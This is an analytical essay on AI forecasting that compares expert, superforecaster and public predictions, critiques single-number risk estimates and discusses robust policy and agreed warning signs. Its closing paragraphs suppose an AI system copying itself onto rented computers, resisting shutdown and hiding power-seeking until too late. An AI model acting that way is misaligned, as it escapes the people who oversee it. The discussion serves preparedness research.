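Over the 68 forecasts, δ was 0.16. If no two people gave the same answer, h and l would add up to 1, so h would be (1 + 0.16)/2, or 58%. Knowing which of two people is the expert would therefore help only a little in guessing which one expects faster progress.

Both experts and the public already seem to have underestimated AI progress in mathematics. In 2025, the median expert predicted that an AI system would solve 75% of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the start of 2031. The public's median was 50%. The question excluded the test's hardest tier, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since scored 97.6% on a corrected version of that tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The public's forecast was further off, but this is only one question, on a subject where AI has progressed especially fast.

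The survey of April and May 2026 suggests that the groups differ more about the distant future than the near one. Their forecasts for the longest software task AI could complete by the end of 2026 were within half an hour of each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured a model from the AI company Anthropic at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year.

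The public's two medians are also hard to reconcile with each other. Going from three hours at the end of 2026 to eight in 2037 takes about 1.4 doublings in task length, or roughly one every seven years. RAND's review put the doubling time at about seven months for tasks that AI completes half the time, and at that pace three hours would become eight in ten months. The two medians may reflect different people's answers, so it is possible that no single respondent expected such an abrupt slowdown. But many members of the public probably chose a year that felt distant enough without working out what growth it implied.

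### An AGI date with a condition attached

The same survey asked about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

Respondents first estimated the chance that a majority of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. They then estimated the year, assuming that this happened. The median chance was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The institute's announcement doesn't give a year for the public.

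The experts' 2050 date is conditional, so the unconditional date for an even chance is later. The medians imply a 40% chance of agreement by 2050 (80% × 50%). For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance has to be 62.5% (0.5/0.8). That is halfway between the 50% the experts reached in 2050 and the 75% they reached in 2065, so the unconditional date would be around 2057. This is only an estimate, because it combines medians from separate questions. It is also a date for agreement among panellists, who might take years to recognise AGI or might call something AGI too early.

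### Accidents and catastrophes

The forecasts for major accidents come from the survey of May and June 2026. Experts and superforecasters both thought that if such an event happened by 2050, it had an even chance of happening by 2035. For the experts, this implies a chance of about 31% by 2035. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the causes forecasters mentioned most were errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

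The institute also asked about an AI-related global catastrophe, using the 2022 tournament's definition. Respondents answered for the panel's slow scenario, in which AI is a capable assistant by 2030, and its rapid scenario, in which AI at least matches the best humans by then. These are the experts' medians.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
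| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Neither row is an overall estimate of the risk, which also depends on how likely each scenario is. Suppose a forecaster gives slow progress a 40% chance, moderate progress 40% and rapid progress 20%. If she accepts the experts' figures of 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress, and thinks moderate progress would carry a 4% risk by 2100, her total is 0.4 × 2% + 0.4 × 4% + 0.2 × 10%, or 4.4%. Somebody who accepted the same three risks but thought rapid progress was nearly certain would get close to 10%.

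Experts may not attribute all of the fivefold difference between the rows for 2050 and 2100 to speed itself, because a world with rapid progress might also have weak regulation. But respondents' written explanations suggest that they do see speed as a cause of danger, since optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time for laws and institutions to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first, which Carlsmith also expects and Soares doubts.

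The experts expected AI to account for most of the danger if it progressed rapidly. In that case, their median probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15%, and their median for an AI-related one was 10%. The institute also calculated AI's share of the total risk for each expert, and the median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. Experts with high shares argued that AI would be involved in almost any catastrophe by then. The share therefore depends partly on what counts as AI-related. For example, a pandemic caused by an engineered virus could count if the virus's designers used AI.

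The announcement gives only the experts' medians for this question. The public could easily give a higher number than experts for a catastrophe, even though its estimate for ordinary accidents was lower. In the survey attached to the 2022 tournament, college graduates' median for extinction from AI was about five times the superforecasters'.

### Why the public is less hopeful

The public expects fewer large accidents than experts and superforecasters do, yet is less likely to expect AI to do good overall.

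Superforecasters gave a 70% chance to an AI accident that kills 50 people in the next quarter of a century, and about 70% of them expected AI's effect to be positive. These views are compatible because such an accident would hardly affect the balance of good and harm for the whole country. Cars kill about 40,000 Americans a year, and most people still think cars are useful.

The public's lower expectations of AI explain its accident forecasts fairly well, but they don't fully explain its lack of hope. People who expect less from AI would expect less of everything, including accidents and cures. In the first survey, experts gave an average chance of 63% that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as electricity or cars, while the public gave 43%. But if people simply thought AI would be unimportant, most should have said that it would make little difference. Asked whether AI would make people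 better or worse at making difficult decisions, 36.9% of the public said better and 39% said worse, leaving only about a quarter for every other answer. Among experts, 58.3% said better.

The public isn't always gloomier than experts. About two thirds of both groups expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with 50.9% of superforecasters.

**Knowledge and effort.** Members of the public may expect slower progress than experts do because they know less about AI or answer carelessly. Murphy and colleagues tested part of this idea by splitting 832 members of the public into a more accurate and a less accurate half, based on their records on 24 earlier questions about events less than six months away, such as Meta's share price. If carelessness explained the slower forecasts, the more accurate half should have been closer to the experts. But the two groups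 were indistinguishable on 50% of the forecasts, and the more accurate group predicted less progress on 28% and more on 22%.

That is good evidence against carelessness as the main cause. It is weaker evidence about the role of knowledge, because someone can be good at forecasting share prices and know very little about AI. Superforecasters aren't generally AI specialists, yet they expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks sooner than the experts expected. But they spent three times as long as the public on each of the early surveys, so they may have learned what they needed. A public sample was less accurate than both of the other groups on the tournament's resolved questions. That is a reason to trust the public's forecasts less, but it doesn't explain why they lean towards slow progress.

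People who agree on what will happen can still disagree about whether it is good. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median respondent in each group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, with a small fall in the share of people working or looking for work. Forecasts varied more within groups than between them.

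Economists and the public differed much more in their policy preferences. Among economists, 71.8% supported retraining workers for an economy with AI, but only 37.4% supported a universal basic income and 13.7% a government job guarantee. The public supported all three. This fits the idea that ordinary people care more about losing work or income, even if they expect the same average growth. But the difference need not come from values, because economists might also oppose a job guarantee if they think it would work badly.

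Professional interest is a less convincing explanation. AI researchers may have reasons to think well of their own field, but the superforecasters were the most hopeful group, and most of them don't earn their living from AI.

People may also interpret a "positive" effect differently when they answer a survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the panel's forecasts, made in June and July 2026, of some of AI's possible benefits. The median expert expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress was rapid, and 85 if it was slow. Experts also expected rapid progress to more than double economic growth in rich countries by 2050. Yet in most groups, the median forecast was that global life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, would rise only from 5.44 to about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040,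 however fast AI advanced.

An expert thinking of longer lives could therefore call the effect positive, while someone thinking of how life will feel could accept the same forecasts and call it neutral. The forecasts of deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria suggest that expectations differ as well. Experts expected 1.65 million deaths in 2050 with slow progress and 500,000 with rapid progress. The public also expected rapid progress to save lives, but saw a smaller difference between the scenarios. Everyone was assuming the same AI abilities, so the public's smaller difference can't be explained by an expectation of slower AI progress. Expecting a smaller difference can't fully explain the public's lack of hope either, since superforecasters also expected one and were the most hopeful group.

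Trust might explain more. A person could believe that AI will become very capable and still expect its owners to keep the benefits, or governments to use it against the public. The question about AI's overall effect didn't specify who would control the technology, so respondents had to make their own assumptions. The institute could test this by randomly assigning people to different versions of the question, such as one in which a few companies control the most capable systems and another in which an elected government closely supervises them. If the public's answers changed much more than the experts', trust would be a large part of the explanation.

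The Forecasting Research Institute had already found that changing the answer format could greatly reduce the public's estimates of extinction, so format could produce differences between groups even when everyone answers the same question. People who are unsure may avoid extreme percentages and stay near 50%. That tendency can't explain the accident forecasts, because moving 62% towards 50% would never bring it down to 35%. Format could matter a great deal for the catastrophe question, where 0.08% and 1% look almost the same to someone who isn't used to small probabilities.

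The public's lower expectations of AI probably explain much of the difference over accidents and some of the difference over AI's overall effect. Values and trust could explain the rest, but none of these studies measures how much each contributes.

### What a fair comparison needs

Pew Research Center asked the American public and AI experts the same questions in surveys published in 2025. Like LEAP, Pew asked about AI's effect over the next twenty years and found experts more positive than the public. But Murphy and colleagues point out that Pew asked for opinions without defining a measurable outcome. The surveys can therefore show that the groups feel differently about AI, but nobody will be able to use them in 2045 to check which group was right.

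Forecasts also need to use the same definition and date to be comparable. The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues counted harm from AI as catastrophic if it cost more than $100 billion. LEAP uses almost the same sum to define a "major harm event" and counts an event as a catastrophe only if it kills more than 800 million people, so the two studies' figures for "catastrophe" can't be meaningfully compared.

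The Delphi experts gave a higher probability than LEAP's experts did, even though their question had a much higher death threshold and an earlier deadline. LEAP's experts gave a major harm event a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happened, a 25% chance that it would come by 2031, which implies about a 16% chance by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a 21.5% chance by 2030 to catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities alone. Fifty deaths would be enough for LEAP, while the Delphi study required more than a million. The Delphi experts may have been more worried, but they could also count damage to democracy or privacy and may have added up losses from many incidents, whereas LEAP asked about a single event.

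A comparison also has to use the same summary statistic. LEAP's experts gave AGI a median date of 2050, assuming that it arrives this century. The AI researchers in Grace's fourth survey gave an earlier date, 2042, for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, even though that standard is harder because it includes physical work. But Grace's date comes from averaging all respondents' probabilities, while LEAP's is the median of the years its experts gave. The two surveys also reached different people at different times. Someone would have to calculate both dates in the same way before concluding that LEAP's experts are more cautious.

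In the first table, the public's 42% is a share of people and its 35% is a probability, so these two figures can't be compared with each other either.

Even a fair comparison of these forecasts wouldn't measure the risk of takeover, because accidents, catastrophes and AGI could all come while people stayed in control. LEAP's experts gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two more of the world's largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress was rapid, but humans would still rule those countries.

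The institute could ask all three groups whether, by the end of 2050, AI systems will be running a national government that people have tried and failed to remove. It could resolve that question in most scenarios where anyone was free to report the answer. It would still have to decide how many years of failed attempts count as a lasting loss of control.

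## Expressing ignorance without a single probability

Even if every group answered the same well-worded question about takeover with a percentage, readers couldn't tell whether an answer of 5% rested on strong evidence or almost none. Some critics conclude that governments should ignore such numbers, while others want forecasters to report how much they don't know.

### Three ways to support a number

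In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for ignoring these probabilities. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to justify an estimate to a sceptic, and that none of them works for AI.

An inductive estimate relies on a reference class, and Narayanan and Kapoor think none is close enough to extinction by AI.

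A deductive estimate starts from a reliable model of how something works. In one Sherlock Holmes story, a thief is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon. Holmes can put the chance of catching him at exactly two thirds, because everything about the thief is predictable except which bust holds the jewel. Nobody has a comparable model of AI. Some forecasters assume that AGI will need about as many computations as a human brain, and then guess how many a brain performs. Even if the assumption and the guess were both right, forecasters could not infer from them whether people would lose control.

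Forecasters are left with subjective judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". People often trust a forecaster's judgement because of her record, but no forecaster has a record that shows skill at predicting this kind of event. The written explanations from the 2022 tournament didn't reassure Narayanan and Kapoor either. One possibility participants raised was that AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally wipe out humanity.

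Even with a better model, forecasters must allow for the chance that the model is wrong. Suppose a model gives a risk of 0.01%, but you think there is a 10% chance that the model is worthless, in which case you would guess 5%. Your total is 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.51%, and nearly all of it comes from the guess.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so someone with a wide range of estimates has a reason to lean high. Her expected score is best if she reports the average of the values she considers possible. If she thinks 0.01%, 0.1% and 10% are equally likely, the average is about 3.4%, far above the middle value. But Bates's critics said people should act on that same average, so the incentive isn't a bias for the purpose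 of making decisions.

Their conclusion about policy depends both on the weakness of the evidence and on the principle that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that bans the open release of AI models has to justify the ban to the companies and users it harms, whereas someone who offers odds on a horse race owes nobody an explanation. They don't object to forecasts of AI's test scores or economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on those.

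One reader commenting on the essay raises a different difficulty, which is that the risk depends on what people do about it. A forecaster may give takeover a 1% chance because she expects governments to impose strict safeguards. If a government skipped the safeguards because her estimate was low, it would make the forecast wrong. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends conditional forecasts for a related reason. An official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening can't tell whether a particular policy would change that chance.

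### Why people give numbers anyway

People who refuse to give a number have to use words, which are worse in some ways. In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Scott Alexander points out that it is "very unlikely" that people will reach Pluto by 2050 and "very unlikely" that they will reach the Andromeda galaxy, though the second would require new laws of physics. Listeners also interpret the same phrase differently. When an intelligence analyst asked 23 NATO officers to assign percentages to phrases like "probably" and "highly unlikely", their answers varied widely.

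Vague words can hide a disagreement. Two ministers who both call takeover "a serious risk" may have 1% and 30% in mind and discover this only when they have to agree on a budget. The comparison between Carlsmith and the superforecasters was possible only because both gave a number for every premise.

Carlsmith points out that decisions imply beliefs about the risk, whether or not anyone writes them down, so doing nothing doesn't avoid judging it. But those beliefs can be hard to infer from a decision. A government might take the risk seriously and still refuse to pay for a safeguard because it doubts the safeguard would work or objects to it on grounds of liberty.

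Alexander also denies that a probability has to show how much evidence is behind it. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin you think is biased if you don't know which way. He compares this to the word "no", which is the right answer both to a question that dozens of studies have settled and to a silly one that nobody has studied. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence there is can ask.

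He adds that a person who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%, and that people who find this absurd are relying on things they do know, such as the world's long survival. But the 50% depends on how the person divides the future into possibilities, and her ignorance gives her no basis for choosing a division. Splitting the probability equally between "destruction" and "no destruction" gives destruction 50%, but splitting it equally among "destruction by accident", "deliberate destruction" and "no destruction" gives it 67%.

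A number can also make a forecaster seem to know more than anyone does. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* explains that its author's figure rose mostly because he changed his method, and only modestly because of new evidence. Alexander cites research in which superforecasters' extra digits carried information, but it covered questions whose outcomes became known. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* describes how viewers take it for a measurement when a well-known strategist says on television that the odds are 50/50, although the theory of subjective probability requires only that his beliefs are consistent with each other.

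None of these replies shows that a government may restrict people on the strength of a guess.

### A die with three hidden sides

Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, would keep the probability but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, explains the idea with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, and have to judge how likely the next roll is to show a star.

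- You know of one star among six sides, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6. Lohn calls this the belief.
- Two sides can't produce a star, which leaves four that might. The plausibility of a star is therefore 4/6.
- One of the three sides you have seen has a star. If the hidden sides are like those, the probability is 1/3.

If you roll a die after seeing only half of its faces, the result is uncertain both because the roll is random and because you don't know what is on the other faces. Turning the die over would remove the ignorance but not the randomness. Lohn thinks that uncertainty about AI catastrophe is mostly ignorance, and that a single probability mixes ignorance with randomness.

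He records an expert's view as three numbers that add up to one: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). For stars on the die, they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, plausibility is C + I, and Lohn calculates the probability as

p = C/(C + N).

The method comes from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics. Suppose a witness who is 80% reliable accuses a colonel of murder. The testimony supports the colonel's guilt to a degree of 80%, but the other 20% doesn't support his innocence, because an unreliable witness could still have named the right man.

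Lohn applies this to two estimates from the start of the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, when the sceptics gave catastrophe a 0.1% chance and the concerned group gave it 25%. He shows that both estimates could come from equal belief in catastrophe.

| | Certainty of catastrophe | Certainty of no catastrophe | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
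| Concerned group | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |

If these were their real views, the groups would agree about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree about the evidence against it. Giving the sceptics more arguments for catastrophe would not address that disagreement. But nobody asked the groups for these numbers, and Lohn thinks, based on their written arguments, that their beliefs probably did differ.

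The probabilities in this example also depend heavily on the formula used. Lohn's formula leaves out ignorance, so the concerned group's 25% comes from the 0.2% of the matter that they claim to know anything about. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would instead give the sceptics a probability of about 25% and the concerned group about 50%, from the same beliefs. For someone who is completely ignorant, Lohn's formula divides zero by zero and gives no answer.

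### Combining two experts

Evidence theory also has rules for combining experts' views. In Lohn's example, one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and 85% certain that there won't be one, or [0.15, 0.85, 0]. The other's view is [0.20, 0.80, 0]. Neither admits to any ignorance. Multiplying their figures gives

- both for catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
- both against it: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
- one for and one against: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29.

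The last figure, 0.29, is the conflict between them. Dempster's rule discards it and scales up the rest, so belief in catastrophe becomes 0.03/(1 − 0.29), or 0.042. Plausibility is also 0.042 because no ignorance is left. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, which gives a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.03 + 0.29, or 0.32.

The results change again if the experts' remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance rather than certainty of safety, or if an analyst treats each expert as only 30% reliable and assigns the other 70% to ignorance.

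| What the experts' remaining certainty means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, from experts who are 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, from experts who are 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

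Combining two experts' estimates of 15% and 20% can produce a belief anywhere from 3% to 32%, depending on the rule used. Lohn calls this variety of rules and results an important shortcoming.

Dempster's rule combines expert estimates of 15% and 20% into 4.2%, which is lower than either, because it treats each estimate as separate evidence that catastrophe is less likely than not. That makes sense if an even chance is the natural starting point. But if both experts started at 1%, and independent evidence moved one to 15% and the other to 20%, then each has found strong evidence for catastrophe, and ordinary probability theory puts the combined figure at about 81%. An analyst has to ask the experts where they started to know which answer is right.

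Dempster's rule can also go badly wrong when experts disagree sharply, as the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh pointed out. For example, one expert might be 99% certain that AI will bring catastrophe and another 99% certain that it will bring prosperity, with each assigning the remaining 1% to progress stalling. Combining their views with Dempster's rule gives 100% certainty that progress will stall, because that is the only outcome neither expert ruled out. Yager's rule gives almost total ignorance, which seems much more sensible.

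Both rules assume the experts are independent. People who forecast AI risk have often read the same essays and talked to the same colleagues, so counting each forecast as new evidence exaggerates how much they know together. For experts interpreting the same evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which works somewhat like an average. With the two 30%-reliable experts, this method gives a belief of 0.052 and a plausibility of 0.75.

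The new numbers are as subjective as the old ones. An expert who can't justify a probability of 25% probably can't justify 0.05% certainty and 99.8% ignorance either. Lohn admits this, and notes that analysts have had more practice with probabilities. He hopes for clearer communication, not necessarily better accuracy.

Plausibility is also easy to misuse. Lohn expects that some plausibilities will be alarmingly large and might lead governments to act more aggressively. But if someone has never heard any argument about a danger, they are completely ignorant of it, so its plausibility for them is 100%. A high plausibility is therefore a good reason to look for evidence, but it doesn't justify heavy spending.

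His two questions are worth asking even if nobody does the arithmetic. An official who hears "5%, with hardly any evidence either way" learns how little evidence there is, which "5%" alone doesn't convey.

### Ranges, and when they are enough

Forecasters can also express ignorance with a range, such as 1 to 10%, and decline to say where in the range the probability lies. This differs from the distribution that Bates calculated for AI catastrophe, which gives the probability of each value and can therefore be averaged into one number. Multiplying ranges quickly widens them in relative terms. If takeover needs three steps and each has a probability between 10% and 50%, the combined probability is anywhere from 0.1% to 12.5%.

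A wide probability range can still be enough to settle a decision. *High level overview on how to go about estimating p(doom)* recommends working out the decision threshold first, because the probability matters only as far as it affects what people do. If a precaution is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 0.05%, a range of 0.1% to 12.5% is precise enough. If the threshold is 2%, the range includes values on both sides of it, and a different approach is needed.

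### Policies that can cope with several futures

Researchers speak of "deep uncertainty" when people can't agree on how a system works, how likely the outcomes are or how much each outcome matters. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that governments usually prepare for what they have predicted. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the government hadn't prepared for a disease like COVID-19, which people can spread without symptoms.

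Robust decision making, which planners have used for defence and flood control, starts from the policies instead. Analysts test each policy in many possible futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then improve it, or choose another that does tolerably well in most futures. They don't need to agree on probabilities before they begin.

Here is a small invented example. Higher scores are better.

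| Future | Monitor AI but allow development | Restrict development |
|---|---|---|
| AI stays easy to control | 90 | 60 |
| A dangerous system appears, and people can stop it | 30 | 50 |
| A dangerous system appears, and people can hardly stop it | 0 | 10 |

The worst case for monitoring is 0 and the worst case for restriction is 10, so a government that chooses the option with the best worst case will restrict development.

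Regret is the difference between a policy's score in a given future and the best score any policy gets in that future. Monitoring has a largest regret of 20, which occurs in the second future, and restriction has a largest regret of 30, which occurs in the first. A government that wants to minimize its largest regret will therefore choose monitoring.

Expected value depends on the probabilities. If the three futures have chances of 60%, 30% and 10%, monitoring scores 63 on average and restriction 52. If the chances are 30%, 50% and 20%, restriction scores higher, 45 to 42. So the expected-value rule can disagree with either of the other rules.

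None of these rules is neutral. The worst-case rule depends only on the worst future on the list, and somebody can always add a worse one. Under the regret rule, adding an option that nobody wants can change which policy is best. Suppose a third policy scores 100 in the second future and 0 in the others. The largest regret is now 70 for monitoring, 50 for restriction and 90 for the third policy, so the best choice under the rule changes from monitoring to restriction.

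A robust approach would be to use the table to design a better policy. Monitoring fails if a dangerous system appears, and restriction does unnecessary harm if none does. A government could instead monitor AI and prepare restrictions that take effect only after a warning sign. If this policy scored 85, 48 and 8, its largest regret would be 5, and it would have the highest average under both sets of probabilities. It would do slightly worse than immediate restriction in the worst case, and its scores would be lower if the warning came too late.

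Mengesha and colleagues tried a version of this approach on four threats: loss of control, concentration of power, and AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks. For each threat, they collected scenarios covering all eight combinations of three either-or features, such as whether anyone intended the harm. They rated how useful various government capabilities would be in each scenario and compared the results under five decision rules. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under almost every rule. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to decide the outcome. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, and containing deployed AI systems in 32%.

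If most rules favour the same preparations, a government could start on them before settling its attitude to risk. The evidence that they do is thin, since the team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities and assigned the ratings itself. Giving every scenario equal weight is also a judgement. Of the 15 scenarios the United States once used for national emergency planning, 12 were about terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities leaned heavily towards it.

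Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They want policies that are helpful, or at least harmless, even if the main assumptions behind them are wrong. Their examples include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. In the Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argue that restricting access to advanced AI would gain a few months at most, because openly available models soon catch up. They argue that governments should concentrate on better defences.

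But one of their recommendations fails their own test. They cautiously favour releasing powerful models openly, though they concede that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They answer that governments should be ready to change course. That works for a law or a subsidy, but a government can't recall a model once people have downloaded copies.

### Tiny chances of vast harm

Even with better estimates, a large enough possible loss can dominate an expected-value calculation, however small its probability. Suppose that human extinction would prevent 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing its probability by one in a billion would then be worth 10 million lives, more than a programme that was certain to save a million people. Anyone can make the result larger by imagining a bigger future. If the loss is infinite, every reduction in risk has infinite value, so the calculation can't rank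 a large reduction above a small one.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an eternity in hell outweighs anything they might give up on earth. Such reasoning could justify almost anything, including opposite policies. Nobody can tell whether a ban on AI research would lower the risk by one in a billion or raise it by that much, for example by driving the research into secret military laboratories.

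One response is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off. This avoids the wager, but a thousand separate dangers, each just below a cut-off of one in a million, would add up to a risk of nearly one in a thousand.

The comparison with Pascal is much weaker for the estimates people actually give for AI. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, the expected number of deaths from extinction among the eight billion people now alive is about 30 million, not counting future generations. A risk of that size would deserve a great deal of attention if the estimate were sound. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that even a 1% risk to billions of people would have drastic implications, so they insist on knowing where the 1% comes from.

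### Warning signs agreed in advance

People who disagree about the risk may still agree on what to do if a particular thing happens. Several AI companies have made "if-then commitments" to take specified safety measures if a model has a dangerous ability.

An agreement to act if a warning sign appears can appeal to both sceptics and worried people. Suppose the response would cost $50 billion. A sceptic who thinks the sign has a 2% chance of appearing expects the agreement to cost $1 billion, and may accept that to settle the dispute. A worried person who gives the sign a 60% chance expects a cost of $30 billion, but is guaranteed action in the futures she fears most.

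The agreement is hardest to keep when the sign seems to appear, because the sceptic then faces the full $50 billion and has a strong reason to argue that it hasn't appeared. Mengesha and colleagues report that disputes over thresholds have held up climate negotiations. AI companies' published thresholds also differ, and outsiders have no reliable way to check whether a model has crossed one. An agreement is therefore more likely to hold if it names the test, and the body that will judge the result, before anyone knows the answer.

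The signs that should trigger action also differ by policy. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* advises that security measures should respond to what a model can do, even before its release, while help for displaced workers can respond to changes in jobs and wages. In both cases, governments need to build the institutions they need beforehand. If a model copied itself onto rented computers, for example, someone would have to detect it, and an agency would need the legal power to make the owners shut the computers down.

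For takeover, the most obvious sign would be an AI system trying to gain power or resist shutdown. But a system capable of taking over might be able to hide such behaviour until it was too late to stop. Agreements could therefore also include signs that don't depend on catching the system misbehaving, such as a country's hospitals or power grid becoming unable to run without the system.
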